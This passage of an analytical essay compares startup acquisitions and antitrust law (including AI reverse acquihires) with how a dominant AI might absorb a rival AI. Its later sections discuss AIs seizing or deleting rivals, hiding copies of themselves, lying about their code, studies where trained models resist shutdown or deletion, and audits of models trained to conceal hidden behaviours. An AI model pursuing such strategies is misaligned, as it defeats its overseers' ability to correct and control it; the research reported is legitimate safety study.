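The reversal depends on how well startups can bargain. In the simple case where k and s are equal, a ban increases innovation in the long run only if s is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the inventors' share of the gain from a sale. If inventors get a third of the gain, the incumbent would have to keep more than half of its customers captive from one period to the next for a ban to increase innovation. If they get half or more, a ban never increases innovation. The model excludes killer acquisitions because the incumbent always sells the newest product, so acquisitions can slow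 innovation in the long run even when the incumbent uses everything it buys.

Letina and colleagues take a less favourable view of bans on buying startups. In a simple model where firms choose only how much research to do, they find that a ban can raise or lower the chance of an innovation. A ban lowers the chance from 14.6% to 11.8% if the startup would get the whole gain from a sale, but raises it from 11.6% to 11.8% if the incumbent would get it all. The chance rises in the second case because an incumbent that cannot buy the startup does more research of its own to innovate first.

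That small benefit disappears when firms can also choose which ideas to pursue. The incumbent then responds to a ban by working on the same ideas as the startup, which duplicates research. In this fuller model, a ban either reduces the chance of an innovation or leaves it unchanged.

A ban on acquisitions harms innovation most clearly when the incumbent would have shelved what it bought. Such an incumbent has little reason to look for innovations itself, so the range of ideas explored depends on the startup, and a ban takes away part of the startup's reward. If the product costs little to launch, the incumbent may want it enough to explore as many ideas as the startup would, and a ban can then preserve competition without reducing innovation. Letina and colleagues think a ban is most likely to be worthwhile when startups have little bargaining power and the incumbent would still earn well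 in competition. Their model covers a single innovation, unlike Denicolò and Polo's, so a purchase in it cannot weaken later startups.

Evidence on research after a purchase is also mixed. In *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation*, an OECD study of 60 countries between 2001 and 2021, Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2025) found that startups patented less after they were bought and that the buyers did not patent more to make up for it. This suggests that some research was lost, though a large buyer may file so many patents that one startup's contribution is hard to see. The think tank ITIF (2026) highlights a more favourable result by Siti Farida and colleagues, who found that when public companies buy private ones, innovation outcomes are better than when they buy other public companies. But that comparison does not show what the private companies would have done had they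 stayed independent.

Roldan-Blanco, Schmitz and Fons-Rosen (2026), in *The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth*, tried to add up these effects using a model of the whole economy fitted to American data. In the model, taxing startup acquisitions reduces the number of startups, as Rasmusen's argument would predict, but incumbents do more research of their own and more of the startups' ideas reach the market. The best policy is a tax high enough to cut acquisitions by more than half, which benefits people as much as a 0.48% rise in consumption. Banning only killer acquisitions brings almost no benefit.

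## How antitrust law shapes the choice between buying and blocking

Existing laws affect how incumbents treat new competitors. A company may not sabotage a rival's laboratory, threaten its founders or pay it to stay out of the market, but it can usually buy the rival if the rival is small. The purchases that economists count therefore result partly from the law. If dominant firms buy newcomers mainly because the alternatives are illegal, their behaviour is a weaker guide to what a leading AI would do, since the AI might not face the same laws.

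### What the law permits

The efficiency effect does not by itself favour buying. The OECD points out that the same motive gives a dominant firm reason to buy young competitors, destroy them, make agreements with them that reduce competition, or deter others from entering. The firm's choice depends on the disadvantages of each method, including any fine or prison sentence it could bring.

US antitrust law is strictest about agreements. AI companies need no exemption to buy a small startup, but a plain deal between competitors to stay out of each other's markets is illegal even if the firms can show it did no harm. In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so they could coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

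Purchases fall under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids those that may substantially lessen competition. Hovenkamp (2026), in *The Structure of Merger Law*, explains how US agencies apply it to firms that already compete. They add up the squares of all the firms' market shares, in percent, to get an index of concentration. A merger between firms with shares a and b raises the index by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

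Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines, a merger is not presumed illegal if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, by less than 100. A firm with 60% of a market could buy one with 0.5% and raise the index by only 60. Buying a startup that has not sold anything yet would not raise the index at all, however strong a competitor the startup might become.

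An agency can still challenge such a purchase. Hovenkamp writes that the law gives ample reason to do so if its only purpose is to remove a potential competitor to an established monopoly. But the agency has to show a probable threat to competition, which is hard when the startup has a good idea but no customers. Agencies have brought few cases about potential competitors since the 1970s.

### Paying for exclusion

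If Questcor had paid the other bidders for Synacthen to drop their plans for the drug, instead of buying it, that would have been an agreement between a monopolist and its likely competitors not to compete, and almost certainly illegal. Buying the drug and leaving it undeveloped gave Questcor similar protection through an ordinary purchase, at least until the FTC sued. A company can therefore use a purchase and a shutdown to get protection that it could not legally pay its competitors for.

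Hovenkamp's *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* divides what a dominant firm will pay for a startup into integration value, which the firm gains by using the startup's assets, and exclusion value, which it gains because the startup can no longer grow into a rival or sell itself to someone else. In the earlier example with a development cost of 10, the incumbent would shut the project down, so the integration value is zero. It would still pay up to 30, all of it for exclusion.

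Hovenkamp proposes limiting dominant digital platforms to nonexclusive licences. The platform could then use the startup's technology, but so could the startup and anyone else it licensed. In the example, the incumbent has no use for the project, so it would pay nothing for such a licence, and the entrant would develop the project itself. The remedy works better for patents and software, which many firms can use at once, than for factories.

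Patent law can increase the exclusion value. In a 1908 case about machines for making paper bags, the US Supreme Court let a patent owner leave an invention unused while stopping others from using it. A company that buys a rival's patent and shelves it can therefore sue people who later develop the same technology independently. Without that right, shelving one project would do much less to keep similar ones off the market. Hovenkamp thinks the ruling was wrong as a matter of competition policy.

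### Standard Oil and American Tobacco

Companies that grew up before modern merger law provide a partial test of how antitrust law affects the choice between buying and blocking. In the 1870s, Standard Oil bought many competing refineries without any federal agency reviewing the deals. Congress passed the first federal antitrust law, the Sherman Act, in 1890, and Section 7 of the Clayton Act in 1914.

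The economist John McGee argued in 1958 that Standard Oil had little reason to use predatory pricing, which means selling below cost until competitors give up, because buying a rival is usually cheaper than ruining it. The usual account had been that Standard drove competitors out this way. A dominant firm sells more than its rival, so it loses more from every cut in price. Suppose it sells 80 barrels a year and the rival sells 20. If it holds the price $10 below cost for a year, it loses $800 and the rival loses $200. Even if the rival goes bankrupt, a new owner can buy its refinery cheaply and start competing. If the rival would have sold for $500 at the start, the dominant firm would have done better to buy it then.

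McGee reviewed the record of the government's case against Standard Oil and found little evidence of predatory pricing. Boudreaux's *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, published by the free-market Cato Institute, likewise treats Standard's low prices as vigorous competition that benefited consumers.

Later economists objected that McGee had treated a price war and a purchase as alternatives. Basil Yamey argued in 1972 that a price war can get the buyer better terms, both from the firm under attack and from others that are watching. Suppose eight more refiners each want 500 for their businesses but would accept 350 after seeing what happened to the first. The price war costs 800 and saves 8 × 150 = 1,200 on the eight purchases. Unlike the chain-store incumbent described earlier, which wanted to keep rivals out, this one fights so that it can buy them for less.

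Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued in 1996 that Standard Oil's dominance depended on the railroads, which charged competing refiners more to ship their oil. A refiner with higher shipping costs has less to lose by selling its business.

The tobacco industry provides better evidence. James Duke's American Tobacco Company dominated cigarettes and then moved into chewing tobacco, known as plug. According to Burns, it won this market gradually, partly through a "plug war" in the mid-1890s. In a separate 1986 study, Burns examined the prices the company paid for 43 competitors between 1891 and 1906. Alleged predation significantly lowered the price of the targeted firms. It also lowered the price of firms that sold peacefully, which suggests that their owners had learned from what happened to the targets.

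These low purchase prices may have other explanations. A company that lost a price war may have been worth less because it was already badly run. A price war can also mislead a rival about the dominant firm's costs, making the rival too pessimistic about its own prospects. *Predatory Pricing* uses "bogus competition" in the tobacco industry to illustrate this deception. Armentano (1971), in *Antitrust History*, doubts the textbook account that the early trusts were predators.

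The American Sugar Refining Company fought two price wars, and both ended when it bought a new entrant and some smaller firms. The wars lowered the price it had to pay for these firms. Most entrants still made money overall, which helps explain why people kept entering the industry even though its largest firm was willing to fight price wars.

Some companies in this period bought competitors simply to close them. Hovenkamp gives the example of American Can, which a court condemned as a monopoly in 1916. Within two years, the company had abandoned two-thirds of the plants it bought, and it never operated many of them.

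These companies bought rivals on a large scale when merger law barely restrained them. This is evidence against the idea that firms buy rivals only because antitrust law stops them from blocking them. But it does not show that these companies preferred buying, because they often did both, and blocking a rival lowered the price of buying it. The same method would not have worked for every firm, since owners can hold out for a better price even without antitrust law, as Mackay argued.

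### Purchases just below the threshold

Stricter merger law changed the form of these deals more clearly than it reduced their number. The 1914 version of Section 7 applied when a company bought a competitor's stock, so companies could avoid it by buying the competitor's factories and other assets instead. Congress closed this gap in 1950 and also extended the law to mergers between firms that did not compete.

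Drug companies seem to have responded to the notification threshold in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues found an unusually large number of purchases just below the value at which the parties had to notify the antitrust agencies. This bunching appeared only when the target's project overlapped with the buyer's own drugs. Buyers were also more likely to end overlapping projects they bought just below the threshold than those they bought just above it.

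Every buyer would like to avoid the fee and waiting period that come with notification, so neither can explain why only deals involving overlapping drugs bunched below the notification threshold. Buyers with overlapping drugs also had reason to avoid an investigation into whether the deal would reduce competition. The bunching is some of the best evidence that these buyers expected regulators to object.

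A rule that made more deals notifiable would expose these purchases, but companies might then find another structure.

### Reverse acquihires in AI

AI companies have obtained the people and technology of several startups without buying the startups. In a reverse acquihire, a large company hires a startup's leaders, licenses its technology, and sometimes buys a minority stake. The startup continues to exist, usually with fewer of the people who made it valuable.

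Microsoft made an early deal of this kind with Inflection in March 2024. It hired co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff, and paid about $650 million for a licence. Less than a year earlier, Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation. The National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of US states, describes Inflection as a formidable early entrant that effectively unravelled without anyone acquiring it.

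A group of senators listed similar deals in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) and urged the antitrust agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. The table lists the inquiries mentioned in the letter and a later one into Groq, a startup that designs chips for running AI models.

| Deal | Date | Reported payment | US inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | FTC investigation |
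| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Not given | Informal FTC inquiry |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Not given | Justice Department investigation |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | More than $14 billion, including a 49% stake | None mentioned |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | None mentioned |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Justice Department investigation |

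These deals can escape merger review because antitrust scrutiny generally depends on whether control of a company has changed hands. A nonexclusive licence does not transfer control, and employees are free to change jobs, so on paper the company has made two ordinary business decisions, as The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* puts it. But the structure is not a complete defence, because federal rules cited in the senators' letter require the agencies to disregard any device that companies use to avoid notification and to judge a deal by its substance.

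The deals also show a weakness in Hovenkamp's proposed remedy. Nvidia's licence from Groq is nonexclusive, as Hovenkamp would want, so Groq may still use its own technology. But Groq has lost its founder and senior engineers, and has been trying to raise $650 million to rebuild with its remaining staff. If a startup depends on a few skilled people, hiring them can remove most of the competition even when the licence is nonexclusive.

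What happens to the rest of the startup varies. Cognition, another AI company, bought the remains of Windsurf in the same month as Google's deal, so Google did not keep everything from its competitors. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, cut 200 employees within weeks of its deal with Meta. Google, Scale's largest customer, left because it saw Scale as effectively part of a competitor after the deal. Meta could weaken Scale as a supplier to other AI companies without shutting anything down.

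Companies probably have reasons for these deals besides avoiding review. A company can hire only the staff it wants, without taking on the startup's debts and other obligations. A licence may also bring a technology to more customers than the startup could have reached. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has blamed aggressive antitrust enforcement under President Biden for the spread of reverse acquihires. Half of the deals in the table came after Biden left office, although the next administration kept the 2023 merger guidelines.

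### The inquiries into these deals

In January 2026 Ferguson said that the FTC was beginning to examine acquihires "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Singh (2026), in *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*. By then regulators had looked into several of the deals but had not undone any. The FTC has not published any results of its review.

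The Justice Department has gone further with Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), the department began investigating the Groq deal shortly after its announcement in December 2025 and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia called Groq "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The department could seek fines, but The Next Web reports that it is unlikely to force Nvidia to unwind the deal.

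Nvidia also paid $6 billion to license technology from the AI startup Poolside and hired 109 of its staff. This second deal makes the structure look less accidental, but it doesn't prove evasion, since a company might repeat a deal that worked well commercially. Internal documents explaining why Nvidia chose a licence over a purchase would be much better evidence.

By late October 2026, the Groq inquiry had become part of a wider investigation of Nvidia. Officials were also asking whether Nvidia had offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍, 2026). No one has established that Nvidia did this, but if it did, it was using technology absorbed from one challenger to make it harder for others to enter the market.

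The same investigation covers Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. Officials want to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open, but owning it could let Nvidia block other companies by rationing their access to developers, even if Hugging Face was never going to compete with Nvidia in chips.

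Unlike the Groq deal, Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is an ordinary acquisition that needs regulatory approval before it can close. As of 29 October 2026, the Justice Department had not challenged it or made the "second request" for information that begins an in-depth review, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

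If a reverse acquihire reaches court under Section 7, the judge will have to predict what the startup would have become. The National Association of Attorneys General points to two precedents. In *General Dynamics*, the Supreme Court allowed a merger partly because a coal company had already committed most of its reserves, so its past sales overstated its future strength. The same reasoning could count against a merger with a startup whose sales understate its future strength. In *Illumina*, an appeals court accepted in 2023 that companies can compete in research before most of them have a product to sell. Neither case involved a company that had only licensed technology and hired staff.

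### Merger law as against property and criminal law

Standard Oil and American Tobacco show how firms behaved when there was little merger law but other laws still applied. Courts enforced their contracts and protected what they bought, and burning down a rival's refinery was a crime. A world without those laws would differ in other ways, but we have no comparable set of cases, so we have to reason about how.

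In the earlier example, the project costs 10 to develop, the entrant expects to earn 12.5 from it, and the incumbent expects to lose 30 if the entrant goes ahead. Merger law may prevent a sale between them, so there would be more buying without merger law than we observe today.

Now suppose there is no criminal law either, and the incumbent could wreck the project at a cost of 8. It would rather do that than lose 30, so its threat is credible. The entrant can no longer insist on 12.5, because it will earn nothing if it refuses to sell. At a price of 4, the incumbent spends 4 less than it would on wrecking the project, and the entrant gets 4 instead of nothing. Both still prefer a sale, though it now resembles extortion. Without criminal law, the incumbent can block the entrant by force, but it may still choose to buy.

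This assumes that the sale is final. If no court enforces contracts, the entrant can take the 4 and develop the project anyway, expecting another 12.5. An incumbent that foresees this will pay nothing and wreck the project instead. The incumbent could enforce the sale itself if it could watch the entrant closely and wreck any second attempt, since the entrant would then have no reason to start again. If it could not detect a second attempt in time, it would want to disable the entrant as well as the project. Two AIs bargaining without courts would have the same problem.

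The incumbent could also pay in instalments for as long as the entrant stays out. Each side then has a reason to keep to the deal, provided the entrant values the future payments more than the profit from breaking its promise. But the incumbent might stop paying once it is strong enough to stop the entrant by force, and an entrant that expected this would be less willing to accept the deal.

Without property law, the incumbent could simply take the project. Whether it would keep or destroy the project depends on the integration value. At a development cost of 10, the incumbent has no use for the project. At a cost of 5, developing it would bring the incumbent an expected gain of 2.5, so the incumbent would seize it if doing so cost no more than destroying it. The incumbent would then absorb the project without buying it, and the entrant would receive nothing.

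## What it would mean for one AI to absorb another

Two AIs that want to cooperate can trade or merge, as companies can. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) suggested in *trade or merge?* that merging would suit AIs better than it suits companies, because it need not bring agency costs. Agency costs are what a company loses when its employees put their own interests ahead of the company's, plus what it spends on supervising them.

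Two sides that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging companies avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has agency costs for as long as it exists.

Dai described a merger as two AIs building a third to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. The third AI would have no interests beyond the agreed goals, so nobody would need to supervise it. The original AIs would only have to check it while they were building it, which Dai thought much easier than checking what code an existing AI is running. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. But if the builders cannot be sure what they have built, someone has to keep supervising it, and the merger no longer avoids agency costs.

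AIs might also avoid agency costs without combining their goals. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, pointed out that companies stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If all the workers were AIs that shared the chief executive's aims, most of that cost would disappear. On grounds of efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy.

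In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a central AI that sends out specialised copies of itself and takes back what they learn. Patel is 25% sure that this roughly describes how such companies will work. The essay also says that one company might not take over everything, because internal plans can drift from reality without an outside test such as profit and loss.

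If copying is this easy, a leading AI has little use for a newcomer as a worker, because it can run more copies of itself, and those copies share its goals. It would want a newcomer only for what its copies lack, such as an unusual ability, data or control of some resource.

### Five forms of absorption

A leading AI could absorb a newcomer in at least five ways, and they leave the newcomer with very different things:

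- Seize and delete: the leading AI takes the newcomer's computers, money or data and erases the newcomer. It gains those resources and is rid of a rival. The newcomer keeps nothing.
- Copy and discard: the leading AI learns to do what the newcomer can do, then erases it. It gains the ability, and the newcomer again keeps nothing.
- Keep and rewrite: the leading AI keeps the trained system but changes its goals. It gains a working system that it did not have to build. The newcomer's knowledge and skills survive, but its goals do not.
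- Keep as a subordinate: the newcomer goes on running with its own goals, under the leading AI's authority. The leading AI gains the newcomer's work but has to supervise it. The newcomer keeps its goals and some means of pursuing them, for as long as the leading AI allows.
- Merge by agreement: the two build a successor with a mix of their goals and hand everything over to it. The leading AI gains the newcomer's resources without a fight, at the price of some influence over the successor. The newcomer stops running, but its goals still count for something.

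Seizing a newcomer's property and deleting the newcomer amounts to blocking it, because the leading AI makes no use of the newcomer itself. American Can did much the same when it bought competing plants and closed them.

A leading AI that copies a newcomer's ability and then deletes the newcomer combines absorption with blocking. It could have copied the ability and left the original running, so the deletion adds only what Hovenkamp calls exclusion value.

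Keeping the system but rewriting its goals is harder to classify. The leading AI has kept almost everything an engineer would recognise as the newcomer. But if the newcomer was a threat because of its goals, the leading AI has stopped an AI with those goals from growing, without the newcomer's consent.

A subordinate AI would be in a better position, though not a secure one. Zenly ran independently inside Snap until Snap closed it, and a subordinate AI would be just as dependent on its owner. Only a merger would give the newcomer something the leading AI could not later withdraw, because neither AI would still exist as a separate system.

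### What the newcomer would count as survival

Whether a newcomer would resist one of these outcomes depends partly on what it takes itself to be. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) considers several things a model might identify with: its weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour), the process running at the moment, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences.

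The table shows how four of these definitions apply to the five forms if the newcomer has no copies or related models elsewhere and no other AI shares its goal.

| Form | Weights | Running process | Model family | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize and delete | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Copy and discard | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Keep and rewrite | Ends | Probably ends | Survives | Ends |
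| Keep as a subordinate | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Merge by agreement | Ends | Ends | Unclear | Survives in part |

An AI that identifies with its goal would have as much reason to resist any of the first three forms as to resist being blocked. If it identifies with its weights instead, it would see even a generous merger as the end of its existence.

Hao and Ho tested whether a model's idea of itself affects what it chooses. They trained five open models on short dialogues that described what the model is and contained no preferences or intentions, with 1,200 dialogues for each idea of the self. They then presented proposals that would end one thing and leave everything else alone. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than before the training. Models trained to identify with the running process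 rejected its termination 52 points more often. For goals, the increase was only 8 points.

In another test, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to an identical system. The untrained models approved 47% of the time, and models that identified with their goal approved 95% of the time. Models that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time, since the same weights would still exist elsewhere. When the replacement was an unrelated model, their approval fell to 18%.

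These were written answers to imaginary proposals, so they are weak evidence about what a powerful AI would fight for. They do suggest that a modest amount of training can change what an AI would fight for. Arguments that AIs would happily merge usually assume that an AI cares about its goal but not about its own continuation, which might not be true of a newcomer.

Many current AI agents also store memories outside the model. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that replacing such an agent's model leaves most of what it records about itself in place, but can change how the agent uses those records. A leading AI could therefore replace only a newcomer's model or erase only its memories, but it might have to change both to rewrite the newcomer's goals reliably.

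### The values handshake

The agreed merger that Dai described is now often called a values handshake. Let U₁ measure how well an outcome serves the leading AI's goals and U₂ how well it serves the newcomer's. The successor tries to make this sum as large as possible:

wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂.

The weight w is a number between 0 and 1. People who discuss the idea often set w to the leading AI's chance of winning a conflict. In the usual illustration, one AI wants paperclips, the other wants thumbtacks, and they merge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

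Suppose the two AIs have 200 factory sites. Half the sites can each make 3 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and the other half can each make 1 paperclip or 3 thumbtacks. If the AIs stay separate and divide each kind of site 60/40, the first makes 60 × 3 + 60 × 1 = 240 paperclips and the second makes 40 × 1 + 40 × 3 = 160 thumbtacks.

A merged successor would compare the weighted value of each use of a site. At a site of the first kind, paperclips are worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and thumbtacks 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the successor makes paperclips. At a site of the second kind, paperclips are worth 0.6 and thumbtacks 1.2, so it makes thumbtacks.

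| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the sites 60/40 | 240 | 160 |
| Merge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 300 | 300 |

Both AIs do better by merging. They could also reach 300 each by swapping sites, so the merger's advantage over trade is, as Dai said, that it saves on bargaining and enforcement.

However, a weight of 0.4 does not guarantee the newcomer 40% of anything. Suppose every site can make either 1 paperclip or 1 thumbtack. The successor always values a paperclip at 0.6 and a thumbtack at 0.4, so it makes 200 paperclips and no thumbtacks. If the two AIs had divided the sites 60/40 instead, the newcomer would have made 80 thumbtacks. The problem goes away if each AI values an additional item less the more it already has. For example, if each AI's utility is the logarithm of the number of items it wants, the successor makes 120 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks.

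The weights also mean nothing until the two AIs agree on units for their utility functions. If the newcomer multiplied its utility function by 10, its own choices would stay the same, but its effective weight in the merged sum would rise from 40% to about 87%. Two AIs that had agreed on "60/40" would therefore still have most of their bargaining left to do.

### When the two AIs disagree about the facts

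The formula with fixed weights also assumes that the two sides have the same beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show that the formula fails when the two sides' beliefs differ. Critch and Russell look for agreements that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If they split the cake whatever its colour, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They both prefer the second agreement, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

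No robot with fixed weights can carry out this agreement. Once the robot sees the cake, the colour no longer affects a fixed weighted sum of the two utilities, so with roughly equal weights it will always cut the cake in half. Dai proposed merging the two AIs by averaging their beliefs as well as their goals, but a robot built that way with equal weights would also split the cake and give each side 20.

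Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent has to judge each side's interests by that side's own beliefs. It also has to change the weights as it learns more:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that this side gave to what happened.

Suppose a leading AI and a newcomer merge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The leading AI thinks some event has a 40% chance, and the newcomer thinks the chance is 80%. If the event happens, multiplying each AI's weight by the probability it gave that outcome yields 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the newcomer's share of the total weight rises from 40% to 57%. If the event does not happen, the products are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the newcomer's share falls to 18%.

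Each side expects, based on its own beliefs, to gain from this rule. The leading AI expects its weight to rise to about 66% on average, and the newcomer expects its own to rise to about 49%. They cannot both be right, but their disagreement makes the deal easier to reach. Under the same rule, a newcomer with little power but good judgement could end up with most of the influence over the successor. A leading AI that suspected this would have less reason to accept the deal.

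The proof assumes that the two sides know each other's beliefs when they make the agreement, and that those beliefs still differ. Critch and Russell add that the agreement is useful only if both sides remain willing to uphold it after their bets are settled. Two countries that share an AI might not remain willing, but two AIs that had handed everything to a successor would be unable to back out.

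*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, aimed to make sharing one powerful AI more attractive to countries than racing to build rival ones. The result also holds for more than two parties, so a leading AI could in principle merge with one newcomer after another. But each merger would dilute its goals. If every newcomer received a weight of 10%, the original goals would have less than half the weight after seven mergers.

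### Why AIs might be unable to merge

All of this assumes that an AI has a utility function that someone can read and combine with another. Current language models are trained neural networks, and nobody can point to the part of a model that contains its goals. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) observes that only certain narrow kinds of agents can negotiate by revealing their utility functions or source code. It suggests that agents built on language models could make commitments to each other based on values, but leaves open how to deal with agents that falsely claim to have principles.

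Defenders of the merger argument have two replies. One is that AIs with readable goals could merge, coordinate better and so outcompete the rest. This assumes that an AI could make its goals readable without losing much of its ability. The other is that two AIs could train a successor towards a compromise even if neither had an explicit utility function. That seems more plausible, but they would then have to find out what the training had produced.

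An AI can also lie about its code by sending the other side a harmless program and running a different one. Building a successor together avoids this, because both sides can watch the construction, though they still have to make sure that neither has kept anything back. A company cannot secretly keep a second copy of its workforce, but an AI could hide a copy of itself that later competes with the successor.

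Dai considered minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could all adopt the same combined goals if a trusted third party checked that everyone had done so. Dai noted that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain to check them. A leading AI and its last serious rival would be in that position.

Agreements that leave both sides in existence may be easier to enforce between AIs than between people. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical study of how parties build alliances through binding agreements, points out that software agents can put collateral in escrow or post bonds that they forfeit if they leave the alliance. This could protect a newcomer that agreed to become a subordinate, but not if the leading AI was strong enough to seize the escrow.

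Human control could be another obstacle. For an AI that lets its developers correct it or shut it down, handing its resources to a successor that would refuse correction would be inconsistent. Its developers would have to approve the merger, which would make it more like a merger between companies.

Today's models cannot merge in Dai's sense. Researchers combine models in a weaker sense, by adding together the changes that two rounds of training made to the same original model. This can give one model both sets of behaviour, but it does not produce a system known to pursue two goals in an agreed proportion. If the ability to merge develops gradually, people may see partial versions of it before any AI can do it well.

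### Taking an ability through training data

Copying an ability is much closer to current practice. In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model so that it learns to do what the teacher can. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that anyone who can send questions to a model may be able to distil it, so distillation has also become a way to take a company's proprietary capabilities without permission. Defences are at an early stage, and how well one seems to work depends on how many questions the copier is assumed to ask.

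A leading AI could use distillation to copy useful capabilities from a newcomer without buying it, controlling it or getting permission. By contrast, a company that wants an engineer's skill usually has to hire the engineer. But newcomers can also use distillation on the leading AI if it sells its services to the public, because they can train on its answers.

A model that takes an ability in this way may also pick up unrelated traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output, then trained a student model on them. The student sometimes developed a preference for cats too.

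If a goal could spread like this, a leading AI that copied a newcomer's abilities might also pick up part of its goals, which would then remain after the newcomer was deleted. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the training often also strengthens traits related to the teacher's, so the student may acquire traits that no one thought to test for.

However, the effect is fragile. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Nief and colleagues found that it also depends on training details. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the conversation began with the same standing instructions as the training examples, but in only 12.9% when it began with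 none. The effect disappeared when training could change all of the student's weights instead of a small set of added ones.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, treat subliminal learning as a more general danger. They cite a proof by Cloud and colleagues that, if teacher and student start from the same model, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The proof is compatible with what Nief and colleagues found, because a small change in the weights need not change how the student behaves. On present evidence, the risk to a leading AI would be greatest when it copied from a newcomer built from an earlier version of the leading AI.

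Egan and colleagues also offer a way to find an inherited trait without knowing what it is. They train a separate copy of the original model on each of several of the teacher's datasets and record how the weights change. A trait should change the weights in the same direction and by about the same amount every time, while an ability's effect should vary with the task. The method therefore divides the average change in each direction by its variance.

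In an invented example, a trait pushes the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three rounds of training, while an ability pushes them by 2, 5 and 8. The ability has the larger average, 5 against 1, but its variance is 6, against about 0.007 for the trait. Dividing the average by the variance gives a score of about 0.8 for the ability and 150 for the trait. Researchers can then exaggerate the high-scoring direction to see what it does, and remove it if they do not like the result.

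In tests with preferences for animals, the method found the traits and suppressed them with almost no loss of ability. The method can fail if a trait helps the model do its tasks, though Egan and colleagues think this is unlikely for the traits known to spread through subliminal learning. A newcomer's goals might be harder to separate from its abilities than a preference for an animal, because they could affect how it approaches every task.

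### Inspecting and retraining an absorbed AI

A company that buys a startup has limited control over the people it acquires. Many of them leave, and their new employer cannot read their minds. The owner of an AI, by contrast, can copy it, examine its weights, question it thousands of times and train it to behave differently. If these methods worked reliably, keeping a new system would be much safer for a leading AI than buying a startup is for a company.

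Researchers test inspection by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, a model had the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and three of four human teams found that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with an AI as the investigator. The researchers trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess it.

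The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue many different texts outside the usual chat format. For the models that were hardest to investigate, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

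An owner could use tools that read or alter a model's internal activity, but these did worse than the best prompting tools, and they slightly worsened the investigator's performance on the models trained more strongly against confessing. One tool meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, so a leading AI that relied on such a tool might reject a harmless new system.

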